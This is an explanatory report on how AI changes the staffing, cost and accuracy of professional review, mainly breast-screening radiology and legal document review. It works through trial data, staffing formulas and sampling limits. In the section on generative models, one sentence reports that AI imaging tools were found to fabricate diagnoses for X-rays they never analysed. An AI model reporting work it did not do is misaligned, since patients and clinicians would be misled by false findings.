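# How AI assistance changes the staffing of professional review

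## What is professional review, and what would it mean to replace a reviewer?

Professional review is the skilled work of examining cases, documents or other people's output and judging them. Radiologists review scans for signs of disease. Lawyers review a client's files to find what the client must hand over to the other side in a lawsuit. Auditors review company accounts, content moderators review posts on social media, and engineers and scientists review each other's code and papers. Software has helped with some of this work since the early 2000s, and recent AI systems can complete parts of it alone. Employers, professional bodies and economists disagree about how this affects the number of reviewers an organisation needs, how senior they have to be, and what they earn.

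Review usually has two stages. First-pass review is the initial sorting or marking of every case. The final determination is the decision that takes effect, and a named person or body is accountable for it.

Breast cancer screening in Europe has both a first pass and a final determination. In the first pass, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), a practice called double reading. If both see something suspicious, or if they disagree, a consensus or arbitration process makes the final determination, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains for Norway and similar programmes. If neither finds anything suspicious, as is the case for most women, the first pass is final.

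In legal disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, first-level reviewers sort documents by relevance to the case. They are often junior lawyers on short contracts, as in the case that *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-analyses. A second-level review or a sample check then tests these decisions and confirms which documents are privileged, meaning the client may withhold them as confidential dealings with a lawyer. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, describes first-level review as the largest block of labour in the process.

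### Execution and evaluation

The economics paper *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates execution, which is producing a first output, from evaluation, which is judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. Gan had a language model score 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution), and averaged the scores within each occupation. Accountants and auditors scored 43, insurance underwriters 30 and proofreaders 48, compared with an average of 62 for white-collar occupations. These scores suggest that review jobs lean towards evaluation but also include a good deal of execution.

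A radiologist's work divides in the same way. Marking every scan produces a set of marks and a provisional opinion, which somebody else can check. Deciding whether to recall a patient means judging what the marks amount to. On this view, the marking is largely execution and the recall decision is evaluation. But Gan's scoring guide gives the task of inspecting welds and flagging defects a 12, well over on the evaluation side, and a radiologist who flags shadows is doing something similar. People also find the line hard to draw; four human coders who scored 200 of the tasks differed from one another by about 24 points on average. It probably makes most sense to classify a mark by whether a consensus panel will review it as a draft or it will stand as the verdict without further review.

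Gan's scores suggest that AI can also do some evaluation. Gan rated the same tasks for whether a current language model could perform them to a professional standard. Checking finished work for spelling, grammar and format scored 90 out of 100, and reviewing manuscripts for publication scored 82. Both tasks are almost entirely evaluation. In Gan's economic model, humans still do some share of evaluation, on the assumption that nobody can fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. This assumption is about institutions, which can change.

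### Five ways to divide the work

In augmentation, a person still does the review, but AI changes that person's speed, accuracy or share of the tasks. In replacement, AI completes the review without a person examining that case. Most uses of AI in review fit one of five arrangements, ordered roughly from the most human work to the least. The order is approximate because a system's settings can affect the amount of human work more than its type does.

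Breast screening has the best data on how AI changes the number of human readings. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about 1.03 million examinations and recorded that change for each way of using AI. Most of the studies were simulations on past examinations.

When AI is a decision aid, it displays marks or a risk score while a person reads, but people make the decision. The number of readings did not change in either of the two studies of this kind, and Sossavi and colleagues conclude that such overlays do not change staffing. Each reading may still become quicker or slower. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check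 every mark to work out which are false.

Triage means sorting cases by risk so that some get less human reading, or none. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two radiologists read the 10s. Initial readings fell by 44 per cent, although a human still read every woman's images. Other designs issue a normal result for the lowest-scoring examinations without a human reader. These designs cut initial readings by 49 to 70 per cent in most of the studies, but by only 19 per cent in one American simulation. Lawyers have used a form of triage for over a decade. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers start from the top and stop when relevant documents become too rare to justify continuing.

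AI can also replace one of the two radiologists who read each examination, with a person settling any disagreement between the software and the remaining radiologist. This halves the number of human first readings but often increases arbitration, which rose by 270 per cent in one study and 305 per cent in another, though it fell by 21 per cent in a Swedish trial. Sossavi and colleagues warn that the work may simply move to arbitration, but their own figures suggest a smaller effect. Few cases go to arbitration to begin with, and the 305 per cent rise amounted to about 15 extra arbitrations per 100 examinations. Replacing one radiologist saves 100 readings over those same examinations, so the net saving is still large unless one arbitration takes as long as six or seven readings.

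The screening programme chooses what role the software plays. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* compares two ways of using the same system. In one, the software's result counts as the second reading whenever it matches the first radiologist's. In the other, it counts only when neither it nor the first radiologist's reading indicates a recall, and a second radiologist reads everything else.

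When AI is the first reader with human confirmation, the software processes every case, and a person then reviews the result and makes the final decision. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes using a generative tool this way to make a broad first pass for documents that might be privileged, after which lawyers still had to validate the results. The amount of work left for the person varies widely. At iKang, a Chinese chain of health-check clinics studied in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026), the radiologist still reads the full scan. If the person reads only the cases the software flags, the software has replaced the human reviewer for all the others.

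The remaining arrangement is AI as sole reader, which in radiology so far covers the easy part of the caseload. ChestLink, a product that issues finished reports on normal chest X-rays, might automate 15 to 40 per cent of daily reporting, according to MedImaging. In 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist; at least one radiologist still reads every other examination. The main study behind the certificate tested radiologists working with AI support, not AI reading alone, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Screening programmes may use the software only if national guidelines allow it.

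The accuracy of an AI-assisted review depends partly on who makes the final decision, so a figure for "the AI" alone is incomplete. In the legal case that Cormack and Grossman re-analysed, a generative tool found 88 per cent of the documents that a senior expert considered relevant when no human checked its selections. When first-level lawyers could reject those selections, the figure dropped to 59.5 per cent, because the lawyers disagreed with the expert on a third of the relevant documents. The lawyers were not necessarily wrong, since professional reviewers often disagree that much and the expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents.

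### Why assisted reviewers can still lose their jobs

Augmentation describes a case or a task. Staffing describes an organisation. The two come apart easily. Suppose that twelve reviewers each get through 50 files a day, and that software lets each of them handle 75. Eight reviewers can now cover the same 600 files. Every file still has a human reader and every remaining reviewer has an assistant, yet the organisation can do without four people, unless the volume of files grows or there were vacancies to fill. (Turning hours saved into posts and money takes more arithmetic than this.)

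Something similar happened in law before generative AI. *I, Robot-Reviewer?*, a late-2024 account by the Canadian law firm Torys, describes classifiers that learn from reviewers' decisions and move likely relevant documents to the front of the queue. They reduce the number of lawyers doing first-level review, but lawyers still have to look at documents for second-level review, privilege review and quality control. This doesn't replace the profession, though it may seem little different from replacement to a contract lawyer whose work was first-level review.

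Conversely, software can replace reviewers at a task without reducing their number. A hospital with a long backlog could let software report normal scans without a radiologist, which is replacement in the strict sense, and still keep every radiologist busy with the rest. So whether AI assists reviewers or replaces them does not by itself determine how many reviewers there will be.

### Three positions

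The boldest view is that AI will replace reviewers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be obsolete within a decade, and some people who run hospitals now support the view. Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospital system, told a forum in March 2026 that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz would have AI do the first reading of screening images and radiologists check the abnormal ones. He doesn't sell software, but he has a financial interest because his hospitals pay radiologists. Another hospital chief on the panel, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is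 less impressive than it first appears because cancer is rare in screening. At the prevalence of about 0.5 per cent that Sossavi and colleagues give for European programmes, a machine that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about 50 times in 10,000, which is still much worse than the rate Lubarsky gave.

The case for replacing reviewers in law comes largely from vendors. In *Five Reasons Why Your Best Document Reviewer Isn't Human Anymore*, John Tredennick, whose company Merlin sells AI search and review software, argues that language models read more consistently than teams of contract lawyers and never tire. His evidence on jobs is one unnamed review provider whose human review volumes, he says, halved between 2023 and 2024. Tredennick still keeps a small team of expert managers to write the instructions and validate the results.

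Professional bodies mostly hold that AI makes reviewers more productive and keeps them employed. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) that AI will not replace doctors, but that they will have to accept that they need to use it. The Doctors Council (2026), which represents doctors in Katz's own hospitals, answered Katz by welcoming technology that strengthens professional judgement and rejecting technology that replaces it. Others objected that his idea was unsafe. The San Diego radiologist Mohammed Suhail told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients. These speakers have jobs or members to protect, just as Katz has a budget. They also argue mostly about whether a human should stay in the process, and they could be right about that even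 if fewer reviewers are employed.

Gong and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, argue that AI reorganises review around fewer and more senior people. In their view, software standardises the routine part of reading, and senior diagnostic judgement becomes the scarce asset around which a firm organises itself. Their evidence is iKang, which went from 400 radiologists to 160 while handling the same volume of images. They do not sell review software, but their evidence comes from a single company, and at least some of the figures are the company's own estimates.

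Katz and Suhail disagree about whether software can safely close a case alone, a question that trials can in principle answer. Whyte and Gong's group disagree about whether an organisation uses the time it saves to do more review or to employ fewer reviewers, and they could still disagree about this if they agreed on every clinical fact.

### Classifiers and generative models

Katz and Tredennick are also writing about different kinds of AI. Most AI in medical imaging so far consists of classifiers, which take an input, such as a mammogram, and return a score or a label from a fixed list. Operators then choose the threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. Vara, describing its own certificate, distinguishes software that marks a region, software that also grades how suspicious the region looks, and software that reports a case alone. A classifier can do all three. The legal tools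 that Tredennick praises are generative models, which produce new text, such as a draft report or a reasoned answer to written instructions. Generative tools have begun to reach radiology too. Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and generates reports, though in June 2026 it was still investigational and had no clearance from the American regulator (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

The difference affects staffing in several ways, most plainly through the threshold, which determines how many cases go to people. Cormack and Grossman found that the generative tool in their legal case sorted documents into a few categories, which left only two workable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them. A classifier trained on 2,000 first-level decisions performed about as well and allowed a cut-off at any point on the scale. But somebody had to make those 2,000 decisions, whereas the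 generative tool needed a person to write its instructions. A firm that moves from classifiers to generative models may therefore need fewer first-level reviewers even for training the software.

Checking a draft report is also different from checking a mark. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot on the image, but checking a report means comparing each sentence with the scan and then looking for anything the report leaves out. Generated text can also be fluent but baseless. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* mentions work by Stanford researchers, who found that AI imaging tools can fabricate diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed.

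Some of the screening evidence would apply to other software. Replacing one of two readers with software halves the number of human first readings, whatever the software is. But detection rates, reading times and the number of disagreements that go to arbitration depend on the particular tool's errors, so those figures from a trial of a mammogram classifier cannot be applied to a model that writes reports.

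## How does time saved per case translate into staff and cost?

The number of reviewers that an organisation needs depends on three quantities:

*staff needed = volume of cases × human hours per case ÷ working hours per reviewer*

In the earlier example, where eight reviewers could do the work of twelve, software raised each person's output from 50 files a day to 75. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per file from 9.6 minutes to 6.4. Output per person rises by half, but labour per file, which staffing depends on, falls by a third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts productivity gains from general-purpose AI at 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. If those gains are in output per hour, labour per case falls by 13 to 23 per cent.

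*FactReview* (2026) found a much larger saving. People reviewing scientific papers took 24.8 minutes with a report from a generative AI system and 95.6 minutes without one, a reduction in labour of about three quarters. With the report, they also identified more of the known problems in each paper. The experiment was small, with 36 reviews in each condition.

Hours per case must include the time people spend checking and correcting the software's output. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from professional tasks, adds the model's running time to the time an expert needs to assess the result, which averaged 109 minutes. It then adds the time a person needs to do the task from scratch, multiplied by the share of tasks on which the model's work fails to beat a human expert's. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and the model's work is good enough half the time. Ignoring the model's running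 time, assessment takes 109 minutes and redoing half the tasks adds an average of 120, for a total of 229 minutes, barely less than the original 240.

### When cheaper review brings in more work

So far the volume of cases has stayed fixed, but clients may buy more review if it gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which volume rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that labour per case falls to a fraction *l* of what it was, that cost per case falls to a fraction *c*, and that the price follows the cost. If the elasticity, ε, stays constant, volume changes by the factor c^(−ε). Staffing then changes by the factor

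*l × c^(−ε)*

If AI halves both labour and cost, so that *l* and *c* are both 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of demand | Volume of review | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the organisation does 41 per cent more review with 29 per cent fewer reviewers. More legal work likewise doesn't have to mean more lawyers. Work increases at any elasticity above zero, but the number of jobs increases only if elasticity is above 1, even in the favourable case where cost falls as far as labour. This matters for a popular argument based on the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, applies this observation to law and expects AI to expand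 legal work and restructure the profession without diminishing it. The economist Torsten Slok makes a similar prediction for lawyers and accountants, as reported by Angelo (2026) in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives that threshold from a simple model of a competitive industry. The price equals the wage divided by output per worker, so doubling output per worker halves the price. Employment then grows if the quantity sold more than doubles, and shrinks if it rises by less. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Later, most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. Employment in broadwoven textiles fell from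 over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, mostly because of technology and changing demand, though trade also played a part. Elasticity can therefore change over time, so a profession might gain jobs when the price of review first falls sharply and lose them when it falls again.

For some kinds of review, the elasticity of demand is probably close to zero. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 to breast screening every two years, and cheaper readings would not change how many women are invited. For demand to grow, the government would have to widen the age range or shorten the interval. Demand for legal services has more room to grow, because many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer. But the number of documents in a given lawsuit depends more on the dispute and the court's rules than on the price of reading them.

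### When cost falls by less than labour

The threshold of 1 applies only if cost per case falls by the same proportion as labour per case. Cost usually falls by less, since the organisation must also pay for the software. The elasticity that keeps staffing constant is log *l* ÷ log *c*, where *l* and *c* are the new labour and cost per case as fractions of their old levels. If labour per case halves but cost falls only to 0.7 of its old level, the required elasticity is about 1.9.

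Two economic models of breast screening, both about image classifiers, give very different values of *c*. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, used costs from Linköping University Hospital, where a human reading costs €2.70 and the AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. In their main scenario, two people read the 30 per cent of examinations with the highest risk scores and one person reads the rest. Over a lifetime of screening, human readings fall by a third, which saves €20,703 per 1,000 women, but the licences cost €20,840. Labour falls to 0.66 of its old level while the cost of reading stays where it was. Demand then has no price cut to respond to, so a high elasticity would not preserve any posts. (The programme as a whole still came out cheaper in the model, because it caught more cancers early and spent less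 on treatment.)

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, put the staff cost of a reading in the United Kingdom at £25.11. AI costs £5.91 per examination, with £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and oversight. Replacing one of two readers with AI therefore cuts the cost of reading to about 0.62 of its previous level, excluding arbitration. Staffing would stay level if the elasticity of demand were about 1.4. Over a lifetime, replacing one reader saves £31.07 per woman invited and replacing both saves £159.55, whereas adding AI to the two existing readers costs an extra £72.79.

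The British figure for a reading, £25.11, is about ten times the Swedish one and looks high. At the radiologist's salary that Hill and Roadevin use, it pays for roughly 20 minutes, and radiologists usually read a screening mammogram in under a minute. The figure may include much of the cost of employing a reader, spread over the readings. In that case, removing a reading saves £25 only if the hospital also stops paying for the time around it. The Swedish figure looks low, because Lyth and colleagues leave out the hours that readers spend on training, administration and other clinical work.

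Clients' prices may also not fall when review costs less. ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech, but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* puts the cost of AI review at $0.11 to $0.50 per document, against $1.50 to $3.00 for human reviewers. But it also cites research in which only 6 per cent of law firms passed efficiency gains on to clients through lower fees, and a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of in-house lawyers saw no noticeable savings from their outside firms' use of AI. Both findings cover legal work in general, and specialist review companies may pass on more. Where the client's price stays the same, cheaper review brings in no extra work, and staffing falls to *l*.

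Even if demand rises a lot, AI workers might do some of the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill posts with either humans or AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's model has employment growing, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4. AI workers take some of the new posts that growth creates, so firms have to grow much more for people to keep their jobs. The simulation can't establish the threshold for real reviewers, but it is a reason to doubt that an elasticity just above 1 would protect them.

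### Growth that would have happened anyway

Demand for review also grows for reasons unrelated to its price. Populations age, companies store more email, and regulators ask for more checks. If these changes multiply volume by *g*, the staffing factor becomes g × l × c^(−ε).

Suppose that AI halves labour and cost, that the elasticity is 0.5, and that volume would have grown by half without AI. Staffing is then multiplied by 1.5 × 0.71, or about 1.06. The number of reviewers rises by 6 per cent, but without AI it would have risen by 50 per cent. A rising headcount therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect on jobs. It also doesn't show that cheaper review created the growth, which is what Chang's argument requires.

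The staffing formula gives the number of people needed, which may exceed the number employed. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29 per cent shortfall of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom. With a shortfall that size, AI could remove more than a quarter of the work before any employed radiologist became surplus. Vacant posts would go first, so future applicants would lose out.

### A large saving on a small part of the job

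Reviewers seldom spend the whole day on the task that the software speeds up. The percentage of total working time saved equals the percentage saved on the task multiplied by the task's share of working time.

Tone Hovda and colleagues estimated the staff savings for Norwegian breast screening in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, published in January 2026. The programme carried out about 247,000 examinations in 2024, and two radiologists read each one. At one minute per reading and 180 seven-hour days per work-year, the readings took 6.5 work-years. The country's 16 breast centres have 70.7 full-time radiologist positions, so reading screening mammograms takes up about 9 per cent of their radiologists' work. The rest includes examining women who have been recalled or who have symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save 3.3 work-years, or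 4.5 per cent of the radiologists' total work. Software that did all the reading could save no more than 9 per cent.

The estimate rests on rough assumptions. The recorded reading times averaged 41 seconds, with a median of 25, but the researchers rounded up to a minute to allow for work outside the timed period, which probably overstates the saving. But some of the 70.7 positions were vacant, so reading may take up a larger share of the work radiologists actually do. Neither correction would bring the 4.5 per cent figure close to 50 per cent.

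The saving is also spread across many centres. The largest would each gain about 0.35 of a work-year and the smallest about 0.05, so no centre could cut a whole post. If Norway moved all screen-reading to one national service, the same saving would amount to three posts. Whether saved time reduces payroll can therefore depend on how an organisation groups its work.

Extra follow-up work can use up the time saved on reading. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, recall work would rise from 6.2 to 10.8 work-years. That increase of 4.6 work-years is more than the 3.3 saved by replacing a reader. On their assumptions, a recall rate of about 4.9 per cent would cancel the saving. This is a scenario, and they note that trials so far have found no change in recalls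 or only a modest increase. If instead the share of examinations that go to a consensus meeting fell from 7.2 to 5 per cent and recalls fell to 2 per cent, radiologists would save another 3.3 work-years.

A companion study, *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025), found that AI would cut the number of readings by 30 to 50 per cent but save only 3 to 4 per cent of radiologists' time at the centres. The software was unlikely to be cost-effective at €3 per examination. At €1, costs with and without AI were comparable.

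Arbitration takes up more of the saving in clinical trials of new drugs, where readers often disagree. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025), a model that scores images of the spine replaced the second human reader, and the share of patients who needed arbitration rose from 48.9 to 59.8 per cent. Although this halved the number of first readings by humans, total human readings fell by only 36 per cent, from 249 to 160 per 100 patients, if each arbitration counts as one reading. If an arbitration took three times as long as a reading, the saving would be about 19 per cent.

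### Gan's formula for human labour

Gan applies a similar idea to whole occupations, using the distinction between execution and evaluation. Human labour per unit of output is

*H = e × s + (1 − e) × r*

Here *e* is the share of an occupation's tasks that are execution, and *s* is the human labour that each execution task still needs, which falls as AI improves. Gan calls *r* the oversight residual, the fraction of evaluation labour that stays human however good AI becomes.

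Gan's numerical example sets *s* at 1 and *r* at 0.5. An occupation that is 60 per cent execution then needs 0.6 units of execution labour and 0.2 of evaluation labour. Execution is three-quarters of that total, so a 10 per cent fall in execution labour cuts total labour by 7.5 per cent. An occupation that is 40 per cent execution needs 0.4 units of execution labour and 0.3 of evaluation labour, and the same fall cuts its total by 5.7 per cent. Gan scores accountants and auditors at 43 per cent execution, so by the same arithmetic their total would fall by about 6 per cent.

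If AI took over execution completely, the first occupation would still need 0.2 units of human labour and the second 0.3. These minimums exist only because Gan assumes that *r* is fixed and the same in every occupation. Gan acknowledges that licensing and liability probably make it vary. If regulators let software make more final determinations, *r* would fall, and occupations that mostly involve evaluation would lose their protection.

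The formula also holds output fixed, so it describes *l*, the labour needed per case, and leaves out any growth in demand. Gan's shares come from scores for written task descriptions rather than from hours worked, and the difference can matter a lot. Reading mammograms could easily be the best-known task in a breast radiologist's job description, but in the Norwegian figures it takes up about a tenth of the week.

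### Does AI stop cost from growing with volume?

Companies that sell review software often promise growth without more staff. Logikcull's *A Lawyers Best Friend*, for example, tells small legal teams that AI lets them scale up document review "without increasing headcount". The total cost of an AI-assisted review is

*set-up cost + volume × (AI cost per case + share seen by a person × human cost per such case)*

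*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a formula of this form for testing AI agents. Experts write the test scenarios and scoring rules once, and software then applies them many times. The set-up cost covers the experts' initial work, and people review only a flagged share of the runs.

The following figures are illustrative. Reviewing a case by hand costs $3. The software costs $0.10 per case, and having a person confirm its result costs $1.50, so confirming every case this way costs $1.60 per case. If people instead review only one case in five, but in full, the average cost per case is $0.10 plus a fifth of $3, or $0.70. Each AI arrangement also costs $50,000 to set up.

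| Arrangement | Cost of 100,000 cases | Cost of 1,000,000 cases | Cost of each further case |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $300,000 | $3,000,000 | $3.00 |
| AI, every case confirmed | $210,000 | $1,650,000 | $1.60 |
| AI, one in five seen | $120,000 | $750,000 | $0.70 |

Both AI arrangements are much cheaper at these volumes. They start to pay for themselves at about 36,000 cases if people confirm every case and at about 22,000 if they see one in five. With ten times as many cases, the total cost rises 7.9-fold in the first arrangement and 6.3-fold in the second. Cost grows more slowly than volume only because the same $50,000 is spread over more cases. AI lowers the cost of each further case to $1.60 or $0.70, but that cost stays the same however many cases there are.

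Staff costs rise tenfold in both arrangements, from $150,000 to $1.5 million or from $60,000 to $600,000. Logikcull's promise can therefore come true only once, when a team switches from reading every case to reading one in five and can handle five times the volume with the same staff. After that, more cases again require more people.

Real prices vary enough to change the slope considerably. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, which collected estimates from 53 people, puts the top of the competitive range for the software at $0.50 per document. At that price, the two AI arrangements in the table would cost $2.00 and $1.10 per case. The human cost per case also varies, because a senior lawyer who trains the software costs more than the contract lawyers who read what it selects. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021),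 which modelled older machine-learning tools, found that separating training from the main review could cut costs by up to 60 per cent when costs differed between the phases, but that a single continuous phase was cheaper when they were uniform. These choices change the slope, but each additional document that someone reads still adds to the cost.

### What a fixed sample can and cannot find

Human cost grows more slowly than case volume only if people see a smaller share of cases as volume rises, or if each case becomes quicker to review. Checking a random sample of fixed size reduces the share people see. The software decides every case, and people review the sample to estimate how often the software is wrong. Kroll's *Combining AI with Deep Discovery Expertise to Enhance Legal Defensibility* describes a lawsuit in which people coded samples of documents to validate the decisions of a generative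 review tool.

The precision of such an estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size, provided that the collection is much larger than the sample. For a margin of two percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,400 cases, whether the collection holds 100,000 cases or a million. At $3 per case, human review costs $7,200 for either collection, while software costs grow with volume. People review 2.4 per cent of the smaller collection and 0.24 per cent of the larger, and software replaces them for the rest.

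The margin of two points applies to the error rate over the whole collection, but reviewers usually care most about a small part of the collection. If 1 per cent of documents are relevant to a lawsuit, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 relevant documents. If the software found 80 per cent of those, the margin on that figure would be about 16 points either way. Reducing the margin to two points could take 2,400 relevant documents in the worst case, which would require a random sample of 240,000, more than the whole of the smaller collection. Breast screening has the same difficulty. Norway's programme finds cancer in 0.63 per cent of examinations, so a sample of 2,400 examinations would include about 15 cancers, far too few to show whether software misses one in ten or one in five.

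A random sample can miss rare but serious mistakes. Suppose the software has wrongly released 50 privileged documents in a collection of a million. A random sample of 2,400 has an 89 per cent chance of containing none of them. Even if reviewers found no errors of any kind in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.12 per cent, or some 1,250 cases in a million. Errors may also cluster in one language, one person's files or one make of scanner. A group making up 1 per cent of the collection contributes only about 24 cases to the sample, so the software could fail badly on that group with little effect on the overall error rate.

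A sample also represents only the collection it came from, at the time it was drawn. A law firm with ten separate lawsuits of 100,000 documents each needs ten samples, costing $72,000 in total, and a hospital needs a new sample whenever the software or the mix of patients changes. Human cost stays flat only while cases are similar enough to share a sample, so an organisation that grows by taking on new kinds of work pays for more checking each time.

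## How much faster and how accurate is AI-assisted reading of medical images?

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without the software, so the two groups should differ only in how their mammograms were read. Most other studies compare a hospital before and after it bought AI, or let radiologists choose when to use it, which makes the AI's effect harder to isolate.

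### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, an image classifier called Transpara, sent only examinations with its top risk score of 10 to two radiologists. It also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or above, and radiologists switched on these marks after looking at the images themselves. They could see the risk score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to make them more alert with high-scoring images and less likely to raise false alarms with low-scoring ones.

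Radiologists carried out 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group without AI, a reduction of 44.2 per cent. These totals almost exactly match a count that treats each consensus meeting as two readings, so the reduction seems to account for that work already. The number of consensus meetings was similar, at 2,023 with AI and 1,958 without. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled slightly more women with AI (2.1 per cent against 1.9), but the false-positive rate was nearly the same.

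These results don't settle whether it is safe to drop a reader, because they leave out the cancers that screening missed. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

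The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20 per cent, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard one. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.2, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority standard. The range also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although the estimate is in that direction.

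Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was about 80.5 per cent with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8 per cent without (262 of 355). These totals include about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, estimated from the published rates. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later. Some might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless.

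The trial tested one AI product, Transpara, with one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall few women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. They were instructed to recall any woman whose examination the software scored in the top 1 per cent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of these women. The result therefore applies to Transpara with an experienced reader checking it, and a less experienced reader might reject fewer false alarms.

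### A different threshold gives a different saving

The 44 per cent figure depends on where the programme sets the threshold for double reading, and other rules give quite different savings. If a share *d* of examinations gets two readings and the rest get one, readings before consensus fall by (1 − *d*) ÷ 2. In MASAI, 7.2 per cent of examinations scored 10, so the formula gives a fall of 46 per cent. Consensus meetings and a few hundred examinations that the software failed to score explain why the reported figure is 44.

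| Who reads the examinations | Fall in first readings |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists for the riskiest 30%, one for the rest | 35% |
| Two radiologists for the riskiest 10%, one for the rest | 45% |
| One radiologist for every examination | 50% |
| Nobody for the least risky half, one radiologist for the rest | 75% |

Where two people normally read each examination, AI can't cut readings by more than 50 per cent unless some examinations go unread by any person. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI reduced reader workload by 33.5 per cent in Denmark's programme, which is the saving expected when about a third of examinations are read twice and the rest once. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a partly autonomous design that left some images to AI alone and cut workload by 62.1 per cent for ordinary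 mammograms and 65.5 per cent for three-dimensional ones. Some programmes have also tested AI as a third reader alongside two humans, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, but this design doesn't reduce the number of human readings.

The interval cancer result applies only to the threshold MASAI used. A programme that raised the threshold would save a little more reading but would need its own evidence that radiologists were not missing more cancers.

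### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to open it in a viewer with AI support. The software, an image classifier made by Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Vara employed some of the researchers.

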